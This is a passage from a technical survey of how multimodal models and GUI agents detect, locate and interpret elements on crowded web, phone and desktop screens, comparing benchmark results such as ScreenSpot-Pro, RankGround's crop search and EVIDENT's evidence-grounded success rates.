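Larger general-purpose models can do fairly well without special training, at least on phone screens. *MUIAnno* (Parvez, Mufti and colleagues, 2026) had people with interface-design experience label 27,367 elements on 1,000 iPhone screens, using 36 classes. About 14% of the first labels needed correction. The study gave five models the same prompt and one example, and asked them to list every element with its box and class. A prediction counted as correct only if its IoU was at least 0.5 and its class was right.

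GPT-5.4 did best, with an F1 score of 0.70 (precision 0.65, recall 0.75). Claude Opus 4.6 had an F1 score of 0.67, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.55, and the two open models 0.45 and 0.42. GPT-5.4 missed a quarter of the elements, and about a third of the items it listed had the wrong position or class or matched nothing.

Parvez and colleagues observed that models were better at the general layout than at exact details. The models usually found large buttons, cards, images and blocks of text, but often missed or misplaced icons, status dots and tightly packed elements. The overall scores combine large and small elements, so they don't show how big this difference is. IoU also contributes to the difference, because an error of a few pixels can make the match for an icon fail but hardly affect the match for a card.

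Older results from web pages show a similar pattern. In *WebUIBench*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 29 models to locate elements, either by naming the cell of a coarse grid that contained the element or by giving its exact box. Most models did worse with exact boxes. Naming a cell would be enough to find the filter panel on the order page, but not to pick out one of the forty cancel icons, because a cell large enough to be easy to name would contain many of them.

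Nested elements are another source of missed boxes. In MUIAnno, an icon inside a button gets its own box as well as the button's, so a model that lists only the button loses recall. Missing the icon is usually harmless for an agent, since a click on the button works either way. Missing a button inside a row is worse, because the agent may overlook an action available on that row, but recall treats both mistakes equally.

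### Positions and groups

Correct bounding boxes are enough to work out most spatial relations. A program can compare the coordinates of two boxes to determine which is further left, but models that process the image often fail to do this.

Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking MLLM-based Web Understanding*, tested this with WebRRSBench, a set of 3,799 questions about 729 websites. In its position task, a model receives a full-page screenshot and four cropped elements, and has to identify the spatial relation between a pair of elements. The ten possible relations are left, right, top, bottom, the four diagonals, overlap and containment. A script calculates the correct answer from the bounding boxes.

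GPT-5 was right in 63.5% of cases on the smallest pages and 41.3% on the largest. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 56.1% to 44.2%, and Claude 4 Sonnet from 23.7% to 14.5%. Larger pages contain more elements, but services may also shrink their screenshots more, so the drop could come from lost detail as well as harder reasoning.

The form of the question may cause part of the difficulty. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored between 4.7% and 6.8%, below the 10% expected from guessing among ten relations. Given the same prompt but two cropped elements instead of four, it scored 16.3%. Further training on this simpler version raised its score to 41.3%, so the model could learn at least some of the skill it lacked.

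Grouping looks much easier in the same benchmark. The model assigns an element to the top bar, left sidebar, right sidebar, main content, bottom bar or "else", a category for things like advertisements. GPT-5 was right 91.9% of the time, and training raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 67.6% to 96.9%. But the groups are so coarse that every cancel icon on the order page would belong to the main content. A model could therefore get a perfect score without knowing which order each icon cancels. In UI-Vision's layout task, models predict the boxes of regions, which also leaves most of the detail inside a table untested.

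In the other six WebRRSBench tasks, models must fill in forms, suggest missing hint text, recognise buttons with irreversible effects, and give consistent answers when a page's colours, button text or layout change. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 91.1% on irreversible buttons and GPT-5 scored 71.1%.

A click test shows what can happen when an agent has to use a relation. Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Perturbed*, took 390 steps from archived web pages and wrote two instructions for each. The direct instruction named the target, such as the "Submit" button. The relational one described it by its position, such as the button above "Email". Three related models, each with 7 billion parameters, did far worse with the second kind:

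| Model | Direct instruction | Relational instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GTA1 | 92.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 86.9% | 45.0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 91.0% | 35.0% |

In one error that Wang and colleagues describe, the model clicks the label "First Name" instead of the field below it. It finds the instruction's words on the screen and clicks them without using the relation. This suggests that high scores on direct instructions depend partly on matching text. However, the comparison doesn't fully isolate spatial reasoning, because the relational instruction also removes the target's own name. A model that is good at judging positions but relies on names to confirm its choice would lose accuracy too.

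UI-TARS-1.5 was built from the same base as Qwen2.5-VL, with a lot of additional training on interfaces. It did better than Qwen2.5-VL on direct instructions but scored 10 points lower on relational ones. More training on finding named elements evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will be better at locating elements by their position relative to others.

Jahin and Parvez tried to separate failures to locate the target from failures to understand the relation. They wrote pairs of instructions that share a screenshot and a named element but reverse the relation, such as "left of" and "right of", so the correct target switches between two candidates. Across 19 models, 60 to 92% of clicks missed both candidates, depending on the relation. Clicks that hit a candidate hit the correct one about 90% of the time for left and right, above and below, and nearest and farthest.

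The contrast was even clearer for the strongest models. On 185 human-checked questions, Claude Opus 4.7 clicked one of the two candidate elements only 62 times, but 60 of those clicks were correct. Most of its errors came from missing both elements, and rarely from confusing the two directions.

By contrast, clicks that hit a candidate were right only about 55% of the time for both containment ("inside" versus "outside") and covering ("visible" versus "hidden"), which isn't reliably better than chance. These relations matter on dense pages, where an agent must know which row contains a button or whether a pop-up covers it. But both relations were tested only on artificial screens. On real screenshots, almost every click by every model missed its target, so the absolute scores are a poor guide to how well agents work in practice.

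Jahin and Parvez also found that the model clicked on or near the named element instead of its neighbour in 28% of Claude Opus 4.7's failures and 21% of GPT-5's, which resembles the "First Name" error. Their rule counts any miss within one box diagonal of the named element, so it may include some clicks that were aimed at the neighbour but fell short. On the order page, an agent making this error would look for the cancel button to the right of "9 March" but click the date instead.

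### A full map or only the relevant part?

Gurbuz and colleagues argue that models should learn from complete screens. If the training data label only the element the agent should click, a model can learn shortcuts that work for those clicks but fail on new layouts. This is a reason to train on full maps of the screen, but not to have an agent write one out at every step. A model trained this way could still list only a few elements during a task.

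Writing out a full map takes time. In ScreenTag, each element needs two tags and four coordinates, so the order table's 320 cells and buttons would take at least 1,920 tokens before any text. ScreenVLM, a small specialised parser, took an average of 0.28 seconds per screen on one high-end processor, compared with 1.29 seconds for Qwen3-VL-2B.

A full map also contains errors, and a task may depend on many of its entries. To choose between the three Lyon orders, the agent needs ten elements: each order's city, date and status, and the right cancel button. If a parser had a 75% chance of finding each element, matching GPT-5.4's recall on phone screens, and its misses were independent, it would find all ten only about 6% of the time. Real misses aren't independent, and text is usually easier to find than icons, so the true figure could be much higher. Still, an agent that relies only on the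 map can't recover an order that the parser left out.

*What's Missing in Screen-to-Action?* (2026) takes the opposite approach. It prompts a phone agent to list only the elements likely to help, with the position, meaning and function of each, and then to reason from that list before acting. This suits a simple request such as closing the filter panel, for which the agent needs little more than the panel's close button.

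Finding the Lyon order is harder this way, because the agent can't tell which rows are relevant until it has read the city in all forty. Tasks that involve comparing, counting or searching need complete coverage of at least one region.

A reasonable compromise is to tag the whole page coarsely and then tag the relevant region in full. On the order page, the agent would need one box for the toolbar but every row, cell and button in the table. Models are already good at placing elements in broad regions, and zooming in on the table would restore detail lost in a shrunken screenshot. This is a judgement based on separate results, since these studies don't compare full and partial tagging on the same web tasks.

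## Locating one target among many

An agent that has already decided what to click needs only one point on the screen, not a list of everything on the page. Suppose the target is "the cancel icon in row 12" of the order table. On the full-size screen, this icon is centred at (1,880, 396) and extends 9 pixels in each direction from there. Current models convert the phrase to a point in one of three ways.

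### Digits, patches and candidates

Most grounding models write the coordinates as text. The right answer here is "979, 367", on a scale from 0 to 1,000 along each side of the screen. Some of these digits matter much more than others. An error of one in the last digit of 367 moves the click about 1 pixel, which still hits the icon, but an error of two in the middle digit can move it 22 pixels down and cancel the order in row 13.

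In *GROUNDGUI*, Xie, Tian and colleagues (2026) allow for this when they train GroundGUI-8B, a grounding model based on Qwen3-VL-8B. In one stage, a frozen copy of the model is given the screenshot with the target's box highlighted, and the model in training learns to match the copy's predictions digit by digit. The hundreds digit counts three times as much as the units digit, and the tens digit twice as much. In the next stage, the model gets a reward of 1 for a point inside the box and 0 for any other answer. Ordinary training on 633,000 new examples had already added 12.5 points on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of small targets described below, and these two stages together added only 1.5 more.

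Other models produce no digits at all. Ouyang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUSUI*, use a method from an earlier model, GUI-Actor, which points directly at the image patches. The model outputs a special token that stands for the action, and a small added network compares this token with every patch:

aᵢ = softmax(z · zᵢ / √d)

Here z is the action token, zᵢ is patch i, and d is the dimension of these vectors. The weights aᵢ add up to 1, and the largest weights mark the region to click. During training, every patch that overlaps the target's box counts as correct, so the model learns that it can click anywhere on a large button. Small icons are harder to target. If the patches are 28 pixels square, one patch can cover parts of four icons in the order table, where icon centres are only 24 pixels apart.

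The third way is for the model to choose from a list of candidates, which can be numbered marks, entries in the page code or boxes from a parser. The harness then clicks the centre of the model's choice. This removes aiming errors but works only if the list includes the target.

### What click accuracy counts

Click accuracy is the share of predicted points that fall inside the target's box. If a model outputs a box instead of a point, evaluators usually test the centre of that box.

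This measure gives every miss a score of zero, regardless of the harm it would do. A click at (1,880, 408) lands in the 6-pixel gap between two cancel icons and probably does little harm, while a click at (1,880, 420) cancels another customer's order. An answer that the test program can't read also scores zero.

A single average score doesn't show why a model missed a target. It can also mix easy and hard targets, and it doesn't show whether the model would still find the same icon elsewhere on the screen.

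### ScreenSpot-Pro and its scores

*ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li et al., 2025) has become a standard measure of grounding on crowded screens. It has 1,581 instructions, with annotations by experts, for 23 professional desktop applications, including MATLAB, Premiere Pro and SolidWorks. It includes no ordinary web pages, so its scores are indirect evidence about web agents.

The screenshots average 3,267 by 1,727 pixels, and the largest is 6,016 by 3,384. In *RankGround*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the targets. The median icon is 26 by 24 pixels and covers 0.014% of the screenshot, close to the 0.016% that a cancel icon covers on the order page. The median text target is about as tall but 111 pixels wide, which makes it easier to hit. Text targets outnumber icons 977 to 604, so a model can have a good average score and still miss most icons.

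At launch in 2025, the best model, OS-Atlas-7B, scored 18.9%. A search method that used GPT-4o to guide the same model through several zoom steps reached 48.1%. Cropping has made a large difference ever since, and scores with and without it belong in separate columns:

| Model | Year of score | One pass | With cropping or search | Setting not stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Atlas-7B | 2025 | 18.9% | 48.1% | |
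| UI-TARS-72B | 2025 | 38.1% | | |
| MAI-UI-32B | 2025 | 67.9% | 73.5% | |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2025 | 72.7% | | |
| GPT-5.2 | 2025 | | | 86.3% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | 2026 | 72.9% | 80.3% | |
| UI-Venus-2-27B | 2026 | 74.1% | | |
| Qwen-UI-Agent-27B | 2026 | | | 76.6% |

*Mobile-Agent-v3.5* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the figures for GUI-Owl-1.5 and marks which scores in its comparison used a crop tool. Cropping helped most with icons. In creative software, it raised accuracy on icons from 44.1% to 67.1% and accuracy on text from 78.8% to 82.8%. With cropping, the 2-billion-parameter version scored 70.4%, about the same as the 8-billion-parameter version without it.

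Writing out reasoning before the click seems to lower scores. The "thinking" version of GUI-Owl-1.5-32B, which does this, scored only 57.0% in one pass and 72.4% with cropping. Ant Group's Venus Team (2026) switched reasoning off for its own grounding tests in *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report*.

In the Venus Team's comparison, which has the newest results from several large developers, Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Plus scored 68.9% and ByteDance's Seed 2.1 Pro 65.3%. Both scored below the best models trained specifically for interfaces, such as UI-Venus-2-27B. The highest score in the table, 86.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, comes from LLM Stats' *ScreenSpot Pro* leaderboard, which doesn't specify whether the model could crop the image or use other tools. Neither the Venus Team nor Xie and colleagues include current models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google in their ScreenSpot-Pro comparisons, so it is unclear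 how well the strongest models now do on this test.

Small leads on this benchmark mean little, because papers give different scores for the same model. For Qwen3-VL-8B, Xu and colleagues list 54.6%, Xie and colleagues 49.9%, and Fan and colleagues 48.7%. Differences in prompts and image settings probably explain much of that six-point spread, which is larger than the gap between the top two models of 2026 in the Venus Team's list.

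### Searching with crops

RankGround shows how a crop search works. Its designers wanted to avoid running a large model on every part of the screen, so a smaller model chooses where to look:

1. The program cuts the screenshot into nine overlapping crops, each half as wide and half as high as the screen. Neighbouring crops overlap by half, so almost any small target lies completely inside at least one of them.
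2. A ranking model with 2 billion parameters reads the instruction with each crop and scores how likely the crop is to contain the target.
3. The program enlarges the crop with the highest score and sends it to the grounding model, which returns a point inside it.
4. The program converts this point into a position on the full screen by adding the crop's offset.

On the order page, each crop measures 960 by 540 pixels. If the program chooses the top-right crop, whose corner is at (960, 0), the grounding model should return (0.958, 0.733) as fractions of the crop. The program should then click at x = 960 + 0.958 × 960 = 1,880 and y = 0 + 0.733 × 540 = 396.

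To train the ranking model, Fan and colleagues labelled a crop as correct only if it contained the whole target. They also made extra examples with the target near an edge, because otherwise the model might learn to prefer crops with the target in the middle.

They compared this method with ZoomIn and MVP, using UI-Venus-1.5-8B as the grounding model for all three. In ZoomIn, the model predicts a rough location and then predicts again on an enlarged view. MVP combines the model's predictions from several crops.

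| Method | Calls to the grounding model | Time per target | All targets | Text | Icons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole screenshot | 1 | 0.48 s | 58.9% | 74.1% | 34.3% |
| ZoomIn | 2 | 1.01 s | 69.0% | 82.8% | 46.7% |
| MVP | 3 | 4.05 s | 70.9% | 83.6% | 50.3% |
| RankGround | 1, plus ranking | 0.63 s | 71.0% | 84.5% | 49.0% |

The ranking step takes about 0.15 seconds. In a task with 30 clicks, grounding would take about 19 seconds with RankGround and about two minutes with MVP, for nearly the same accuracy.

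Cropping is less useful when the targets are easy to see. On ScreenSpot-V2, an easier test that includes web pages, the same model scored 96.3% with the whole screenshot, 95.4% with RankGround and 94.2% with ZoomIn. An agent that crops before every click would therefore be slower on simple pages and perhaps slightly less accurate.

A crop can also cut away what the instruction refers to. Two of the nine crops contain the cancel icon in row 12, and both are correct under RankGround's rule. But one starts 270 pixels down the page, partway through row 7. A model that counts twelve rows from the top of that crop will click in row 18. Both crops also leave out the left half of the screen, which would matter if the instruction identified the order by a number in the first column.

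### When the first crop misses

If RankGround chooses a crop without the target, the grounding model can't find it. Some crop contained the whole target in 99.75% of cases, but the ranking model put a correct one first in only 88.2%. Its error rate was 19.9% for icons and 5.5% for text targets. The error rate was highest, at 41.9%, for Origin, a program that makes scientific charts and has toolbars full of similar chart icons.

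In 54.6% of these errors, the top two crops had scores within 0.05 of each other. Fan and colleagues tested whether trying more crops would help by running the grounding model on several and keeping the answer with the most confident coordinates. Accuracy fell from 71.0% with one crop to 64.0% with two and 56.9% with three. The model could assign high confidence to a point in a crop that didn't contain the target. Using extra crops only when confidence was low gave 68.4%, still below the accuracy with one crop.

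Fan and colleagues' conclusion that most of the accuracy still to be gained depends on choosing the right region, rather than predicting the coordinates, looks too strong for icons. RankGround with UI-Venus-1.5-8B misses about 51 icons in 100, and a wrong crop can explain only about 20 of those misses. In the other roughly 31, the enlarged crop contained the icon and the model still clicked somewhere else.

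Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *DRS-GUI*, let the search change its mind before it commits to a region. Their program first uses a parser to list the elements on the screen with short descriptions. A text model then scores how closely each description matches the instruction. From these scores the program can make three kinds of move:

- Focus shrinks the view to a box around the best-matching 15% of elements, after removing any that lie far from the rest.
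- Shift moves the view to good matches elsewhere on the screen.
- Scatter enlarges the view, by at most half, to take in good matches just outside it.

The program tries up to eight moves and keeps all the regions it has visited in a tree, so it can return to an earlier one. When choosing the next move, it favours those that have worked well so far but gives a bonus to those it has rarely tried. It rates every region R by:

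r(R) = 0.4 × relevance + 0.4 × coverage + 0.2 × concentration

Relevance is the average match between a region's elements and the instruction, with more weight on clickable elements. Coverage is the share of the region that elements fill. Concentration is high when a few elements match much better than the others. The grounding model receives only the highest-rated region, so the search adds no calls to that model.

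This raised the ScreenSpot-Pro score of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 26.8% to 40.9% and that of UGround-V1-7B from 31.4% to 45.7%, without any training. Some of the gain comes from Focus rather than from being able to go back. On ScreenSpot-V2, Focus alone raised UGround's accuracy from 87.6% to 89.8%, and adding the other two moves raised it to 91.8%. Liu and colleagues don't separate the effects of the moves on any other test.

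This search would probably fail on the order page. All forty cancel icons would get nearly the same description, and the text scores don't depend on which row an icon is in. Focus keeps about 48 of the table's 320 elements, so it could return a tall strip containing every cancel icon. The strip would be easier to read than the whole page, but the model would still have to find row 12.

### Dropping patches instead of cropping

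FocusUI reduces the input by dropping individual patches instead of cropping the screenshot to a rectangle. A screenshot of 2,560 by 1,440 pixels produces about 4,700 patch tokens, and most of them represent background or controls unrelated to the instruction. A small network scores each patch against the instruction and keeps only the highest-scoring ones, for example the top 30%. It learns from how much each patch overlaps the target and whether the patch belongs to a large plain area.

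Deleting the other patches works badly, because the model uses their order and positions to locate things. With half the patches deleted, a model with 3 billion parameters scored 29.2% on ScreenSpot-Pro. Ouyang and colleagues instead replaced each unbroken run of deleted patches with one marker at the position of the run's last patch. With the same share of patches kept, the score was 42.3%.

Keeping only 30% of the patches cut the 7-billion-parameter version's time per target from 1.75 to 1.22 seconds and lowered its score from 48.3% to 45.1%. The remaining patches stay in their original positions on the page, so the method can keep both a row number at the left and an icon at the right. But it doesn't enlarge anything, and it can discard the target, as a bad crop can. When the 7-billion-parameter version kept the highest-ranked quarter of patches, it lost about 16% of the target area.

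### The same icon in different places

All of these scores come from testing each target at one position. In *SCREENHAYSTACK*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether position alone changes the result. They took ten desktop screenshots of 3,360 by 1,924 pixels and pasted in one of three simple targets: a red star, a red circle marked "OK", or a clock face with the word "clock" beside it. They moved each target through a 40 by 40 grid of positions on each screenshot and asked the model to click it, using the same instruction for a given target every time, for a total of 48,000 probes.

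The probes were run on five open models: Qwen3-VL-8B, Qwen3-VL-32B, GTA1-7B, UI-TARS-1.5-7B and UI-Venus-Ground-7B. These models score about 40% to 55% on ScreenSpot-Pro, well below the best models of 2026, so newer models may have smaller or different weaknesses.

Every model often missed targets in certain areas of the screen, which Li and colleagues call blind zones. Qwen3-VL-32B was weak in a band near the middle, and UI-Venus in a narrow vertical strip. GTA1 and UI-TARS were weaker towards the right, where the order page has its cancel icons. The smaller Qwen model had only scattered weak spots and did far better than the larger one.

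The table below gives overall accuracy, calculated from the relative drops that Li and colleagues published. A weak cell is a grid position where accuracy was below 80%.

| Model | Overall accuracy on probes | Weak cells | Accuracy in weak cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 92% | 8.2% | 70.5% |
| UI-Venus-Ground-7B | 86% | 22.0% | 47.4% |
| GTA1-7B | 79% | 46.3% | 66.5% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 73% | 62.8% | 64.8% |
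| Qwen3-VL-32B | 61% | 45.6% | 19.5% |

Each cell is based on only 30 clicks, so a single weak cell may be due to chance, but a wide band of weak cells is unlikely to be. All the probes also use the same screen size, so some of the weakness may be specific to that size.

Li and colleagues therefore checked the maps against real targets. For each model, they marked the weakest fifth of the grid and compared the model's accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro targets inside and outside it. All five models were less accurate inside, by 11.3 percentage points on average. The gap was 16.1 points for Qwen3-VL-8B (52.9% outside and 36.8% inside) and 7.1 points for Qwen3-VL-32B. This comparison can't prove that position is the cause, since programs may put their smallest or strangest icons in those areas. But for Qwen3-VL-8B, the gap remained when they compared targets of the same type, on the same platform or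 in the same kind of application.

The stronger evidence comes from moving the real targets. Li and colleagues slid the whole screenshot sideways or up and down, and whatever left one edge came back at the opposite edge. For a shift of (Δx, Δy) on a screen W pixels wide and H pixels high, a pixel at (x, y) moves to:

x′ = (x + Δx) mod W, and y′ = (y + Δy) mod H

| Move | Average change in accuracy |
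|---|---|
| From outside a weak zone to inside | −17.6 points |
| From inside a weak zone to outside | +8.1 points |
| From one place outside to another outside | −0.6 points |
| From one place inside to another inside | −0.4 points |

GTA1 lost the most accuracy, 30.2 points, and Qwen3-VL-32B gained the most, 15.8 points. Both kinds of move changed accuracy in the same direction for every model.

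This design separates position from meaning because the icon, its size, the wording of the instruction and nearly everything around the icon stay the same. A model that doesn't know what the icon means should fail about equally often in both places. Sliding the screenshot without moving the target across the boundary hardly changes accuracy, even though it produces screens just as strange as those from slides that cross it, with a toolbar in the middle or a window split in two. Li and colleagues also located the weak zones with separate probes, so they didn't draw them around real targets the model had already missed.

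### Why some places are harder

A scaling bug like the one Han found in a web harness would push every click in a consistent direction. Li and colleagues checked Qwen3-VL-8B for this pattern using a measure that is 1 when all errors point the same way and near 0 when they point in all directions. The measure was 0.128 inside the weak zones and 0.247 outside, so a shared shift doesn't explain the zones. The borders between image patches don't explain them either. Targets close to a border were harder for Qwen3-VL-8B (49.0% accuracy against 54.1%) but slightly easier for Qwen3-VL-32B.

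Another possible cause is training data. Menus and toolbars occupy some parts of the screen far more often than others, so a model may see few targets elsewhere. The training sets of most strong models aren't public, so Li and colleagues created the problem themselves. They trained two models to click a pasted icon after removing the training examples in certain ranges of x, certain ranges of y, or an area defined by both. They then tested the models on the whole screen, and again after adding examples in the missing places:

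| Missing training positions | Phi-3.5-Vision, before → after | Qwen3-VL-8B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges of x | 76.9% → 91.3% | 94.4% → 97.3% |
| Ranges of y | 79.3% → 89.5% | 95.3% → 97.9% |
| An area defined by both | 53.9% → 82.2% | 77.4% → 94.1% |

Gaps in training data can therefore produce weak zones. Whether they produced the zones in the five published models is still unknown.

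The same remedy helped less on real data. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 50.3% on ScreenSpot-Pro before further training and 59.5% after training on Click-100k, a public set of about 101,000 grounding examples. Adding cropped and padded copies of examples raised the score to 60.4% when the targets were placed at random, and to 61.5% when the same number of copies had targets in the model's weak zones. Targeting the weak zones gave better results than random placement in all three training runs, but by only about one point on average.

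## Interpreting what an element means and does

An agent can click the exact centre of an icon and still be wrong about what the icon does. Semantic interpretation has five parts, and an agent may need all of them to cancel one order on the order page:

| Part | On the order page | A possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a label or icon | The symbol in the row is a crossed circle, and the status is "Packed" | Taking the crossed circle for a clock |
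| Inferring the function | The crossed circle cancels the order | Expecting it to hide the row |
| Reading the state | An arrow beside "Customer" means that the site has sorted the table by name | Assuming that the newest orders come first |
| Predicting the result of a click | A confirmation dialog will open | Stopping at the dialog, with the order still active |
| Matching the user's words to the site's | "Unshipped" includes "Packed" | Searching for "unshipped" and finding nothing |

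Misreading the state of a page can look like bad planning because both can lead to the same click. An agent that wrongly thinks the table is sorted from newest to oldest will take the first unshipped Lyon order, in row 7, for the most recent one. An agent whose plan skips comparing the dates will click in the same place. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* classifies the first mistake as "visual state misunderstanding", which also includes wrongly believing that a dropdown is open or that a filter has taken effect.

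Models may find it harder to tell what state an element is in than what it does. *GUI Knowledge Bench* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) contains 3,483 questions about 292 applications on the web, phones and desktops. The relevant element was marked on each screenshot, so the model didn't have to find it. Models generally knew what individual elements did, but were worse at tracking states, such as whether a button was enabled or a switch was on. They also often confused clicks with other kinds of action.

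### Where the clues come from

A visible text label is usually the clearest clue to an element's function. Without one, an agent can use the element's appearance, its neighbours and conventions learned in training. A grey icon is probably disabled, a column heading describes the values below it, and three vertical dots usually open a menu. The menu convention isn't stated on the page, so a model that hasn't learned it can detect the dots accurately but fail to identify their function.

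Crowded pages weaken several of these clues at once. Small icons have no room for labels, and the column headings may scroll out of view. On the order page, all forty crossed circles look identical and mean "cancel", so only the row shows which order each one cancels. But the text closest to an icon may belong to the order above or below.

The same symbol can also have different functions. A crossed circle in the filter panel might clear a filter, and one in the toolbar might cancel every selected order. *AutoGUI-v2* tests whether models can tell such elements apart by grouping those that look alike but do different things. One element is highlighted, and the model must choose what will happen after a particular action, such as a double-click. Some of the wrong answer choices describe what the lookalikes do, and others describe unrelated functions on the same screen. Models often chose a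 lookalike's function, which suggests that they relied on appearance and made too little use of context.

### Function, interaction and consequences

*MPR-GUI* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests three of these skills with separate multiple-choice questions about phone screens. Function questions ask what an element is for. Interaction questions ask how to use it, for example by tapping, swiping or pressing and holding. Consequence questions ask what an action will do, such as open a page, delete an item or show an error.

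GPT-4o drafted the questions, and six people checked them. The instructions for function questions required answers that combined at least three visible clues, such as a label, an icon, a colour or a neighbouring element, and ruled out knowledge of the particular app. Each question has four options, so guessing would give 25%. The English scores were:

| Model | Function | Interaction | Consequences |
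|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.0% | 93.4% | 86.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.0% | 93.2% | 85.0% |
| UI-TARS-7B-DPO | 80.8% | 88.8% | 76.2% |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 67.1% | 82.8% | 64.8% |
| ShowUI-2B | 64.7% | 84.7% | 67.8% |

The last three models had special training in operating interfaces, yet they did worse than the general model Qwen2.5-VL-7B on all three kinds of question. Learning to carry out actions evidently doesn't guarantee a better understanding of what those actions do.

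Every model did best on the interaction questions, but these may be easier. The instructions for these questions required at least one option that treated a static element as interactive, and a model may be able to rule that option out without knowing the right gesture.

The benchmark also has matching screens and questions in six languages, with 2,156 questions in each. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's function score was 6 to 9 points lower in the other five languages than in English, although the layouts and icons were almost the same. So its answers depended partly on words, but the lower scores could come from trouble reading the labels, the questions or both.

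These questions leave out much of what makes a dense web page difficult. They cover only phone screens, and a question about one element already points the model to it. A model could explain the crossed circle correctly and still overlook the grey version beside an order that has already shipped. Predicting consequences matters most when an action can't be undone, which is why the web benchmark WebRRSBench tests irreversible buttons separately.

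### When the request and the page don't match

A user's request may use words that appear nowhere on the site, or depend on something the user never states. Nam, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *EVIDENT*, built 220 tasks on live websites around three gaps between requests and pages:

- **Vocabulary:** A user asks the US National Weather Service site whether a "storm warning board" is active around Oklahoma City. The agent has to connect this phrase with the site's alerts, warnings, watches and advisories.
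- **Context:** A user with a tiny apartment wants something from IKEA for a cousin who sometimes stays overnight. The agent has to infer that the furniture must provide a bed without filling the room.
- **Visual evidence:** A user wants Nike Dunk sneakers on eBay, but only from a listing with a visible authenticity badge. The agent has to find the badge and can't assume it from the brand or price.

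For each task, annotators listed the facts an agent must see before it can justify an answer. For the sneakers, the agent must see a relevant listing and its badge. The lists don't require a particular product or route through the site. When two annotators independently wrote lists for 50 tasks, they agreed on the requirements for 48.

Each run then gets three yes-or-no marks. Mark s is 1 if the answer completes the task, e is 1 if the agent saw all the required evidence, and g is 1 if that evidence supports the answer's main claims. Averaging over all tasks gives three success rates:

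- task success = average of s
- evidence success = average of s × e
- grounded success = average of s × e × g

An agent that names a real sneaker listing that has a badge, but never saw the badge, could therefore get credit for task success but not for evidence success.

Nam and colleagues tested three commercial models and three smaller open ones, with a limit of 50 steps per task. The table combines their English and Korean results for the commercial models. Each cell lists task success, evidence success and grounded success, in that order.

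| Gap | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary (77 tasks) | 82% → 70% → 64% | 62% → 53% → 44% | 78% → 56% → 48% |
| Context (71 tasks) | 83% → 73% → 42% | 51% → 39% → 27% | 70% → 34% → 15% |
| Visual evidence (72 tasks) | 85% → 68% → 39% | 69% → 56% → 33% | 79% → 50% → 31% |

All three models did slightly better on the visual tasks than on the vocabulary tasks when measured by task success, but worse when measured by grounded success. Agents often gave plausible answers to visual tasks without seeing the evidence, or added claims that the evidence didn't support.

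The open models did especially poorly on the Korean tasks. MolmoWeb-8B's grounded success was 45.7% in English and 4.7% in Korean. The two sets use different websites, so language may not be the only cause.

In a separate assessment of the English tasks, the commercial agents identified the user's goal in 91.2% of cases but supported their choice with evidence from the site in only 52.5%. In one run, a user with no technical background asked for a beginner's data analytics certificate on Coursera. The agent waited on the home page, opened no course page, and recommended a Google certificate as suitable for beginners. The recommendation may well have been good, but the agent never checked whether the certificate suited beginners. Better recognition of icons or labels wouldn't have fixed this, because the agent didn't look for the evidence.

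Telling the agent not to rely on its own knowledge didn't help either. For Gemini on the English tasks, the instruction lowered task success from 87.1% to 71.4% and grounded success from 55.7% to 48.6%.

The visual scores are less certain than the others. A judge model, Qwen3-VL-235B, turns each screenshot into a text record and then compares the agent's answer with that record. It gave the same overall verdict as people in about 95% of the vocabulary runs they checked, but only 86% of the visual ones. In one furniture task, the text record left out the round tabletop and slim legs in a product photo, so the judge rejected claims that the photo supported. Some of the agents' apparent weakness on visual evidence may therefore be due to the judge's errors.

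### Reasoning requests and missing elements

*VenusBench-GD* has 6,166 requests to locate elements. Its basic tasks identify targets by type or text, position, or appearance. It also has three advanced tasks:

- **Function (700 requests):** The request gives a purpose, such as turning on the device's GPS. To write these requests, a model compared the screen before and after a click and proposed what the element did, and people checked the result.
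- **Reasoning (1,107 requests):** The model has to compare or calculate, for example to find the ticket with the third-highest price and the latest departure.
- **Refusal (900 requests):** The element doesn't exist. To create these requests, the benchmark's designers changed the type, text, position or appearance in a valid one, for example by moving a blue circular icon from the upper left corner to the upper right.

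The prompt tells the model to return the coordinates (−1, −1) if a request is impossible. The table compares some of the stronger models from the benchmark's launch in 2025, with the basic position task included for reference:

| Model | Position | Function | Reasoning | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 73.2% | 50.1% | 31.4% | 78.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 77.2% | 47.7% | 24.8% | 63.8% |
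| GTA1-32B | 76.8% | 67.1% | 38.8% | 0% |
| Holo1.5-72B | 84.8% | 69.4% | 40.4% | 0% |
| UI-Venus-Ground-72B | 78.8% | 68.9% | 46.2% | 51.3% |

Of the 18 models trained specifically for interfaces, 13 scored zero on refusal. *VenusBench-GD* attributes this to overfitting, and training that always rewards a click could well have that effect. But the scoring accepts only a refusal in the specified form, so a model that can output only click coordinates would score zero even if it had some internal sign that the element was missing.

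This weakness is especially risky on a dense page, because some element nearly always resembles the requested one. If a user asks to cancel an order from Lille and the table shows none, an agent that always clicks may choose an order from Lyon instead. Refusing at once can also be wrong, since the order may be further down. A web agent should scroll or search before it concludes that the order doesn't exist, but a test based on a single screenshot can't check whether it does.

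The closed models' results on function are hard to interpret. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10.0% on function and only 9.0% on the basic task of finding an element by its type or text. It probably had trouble giving coordinates in the expected form, so its function score is poor evidence of what it understands.

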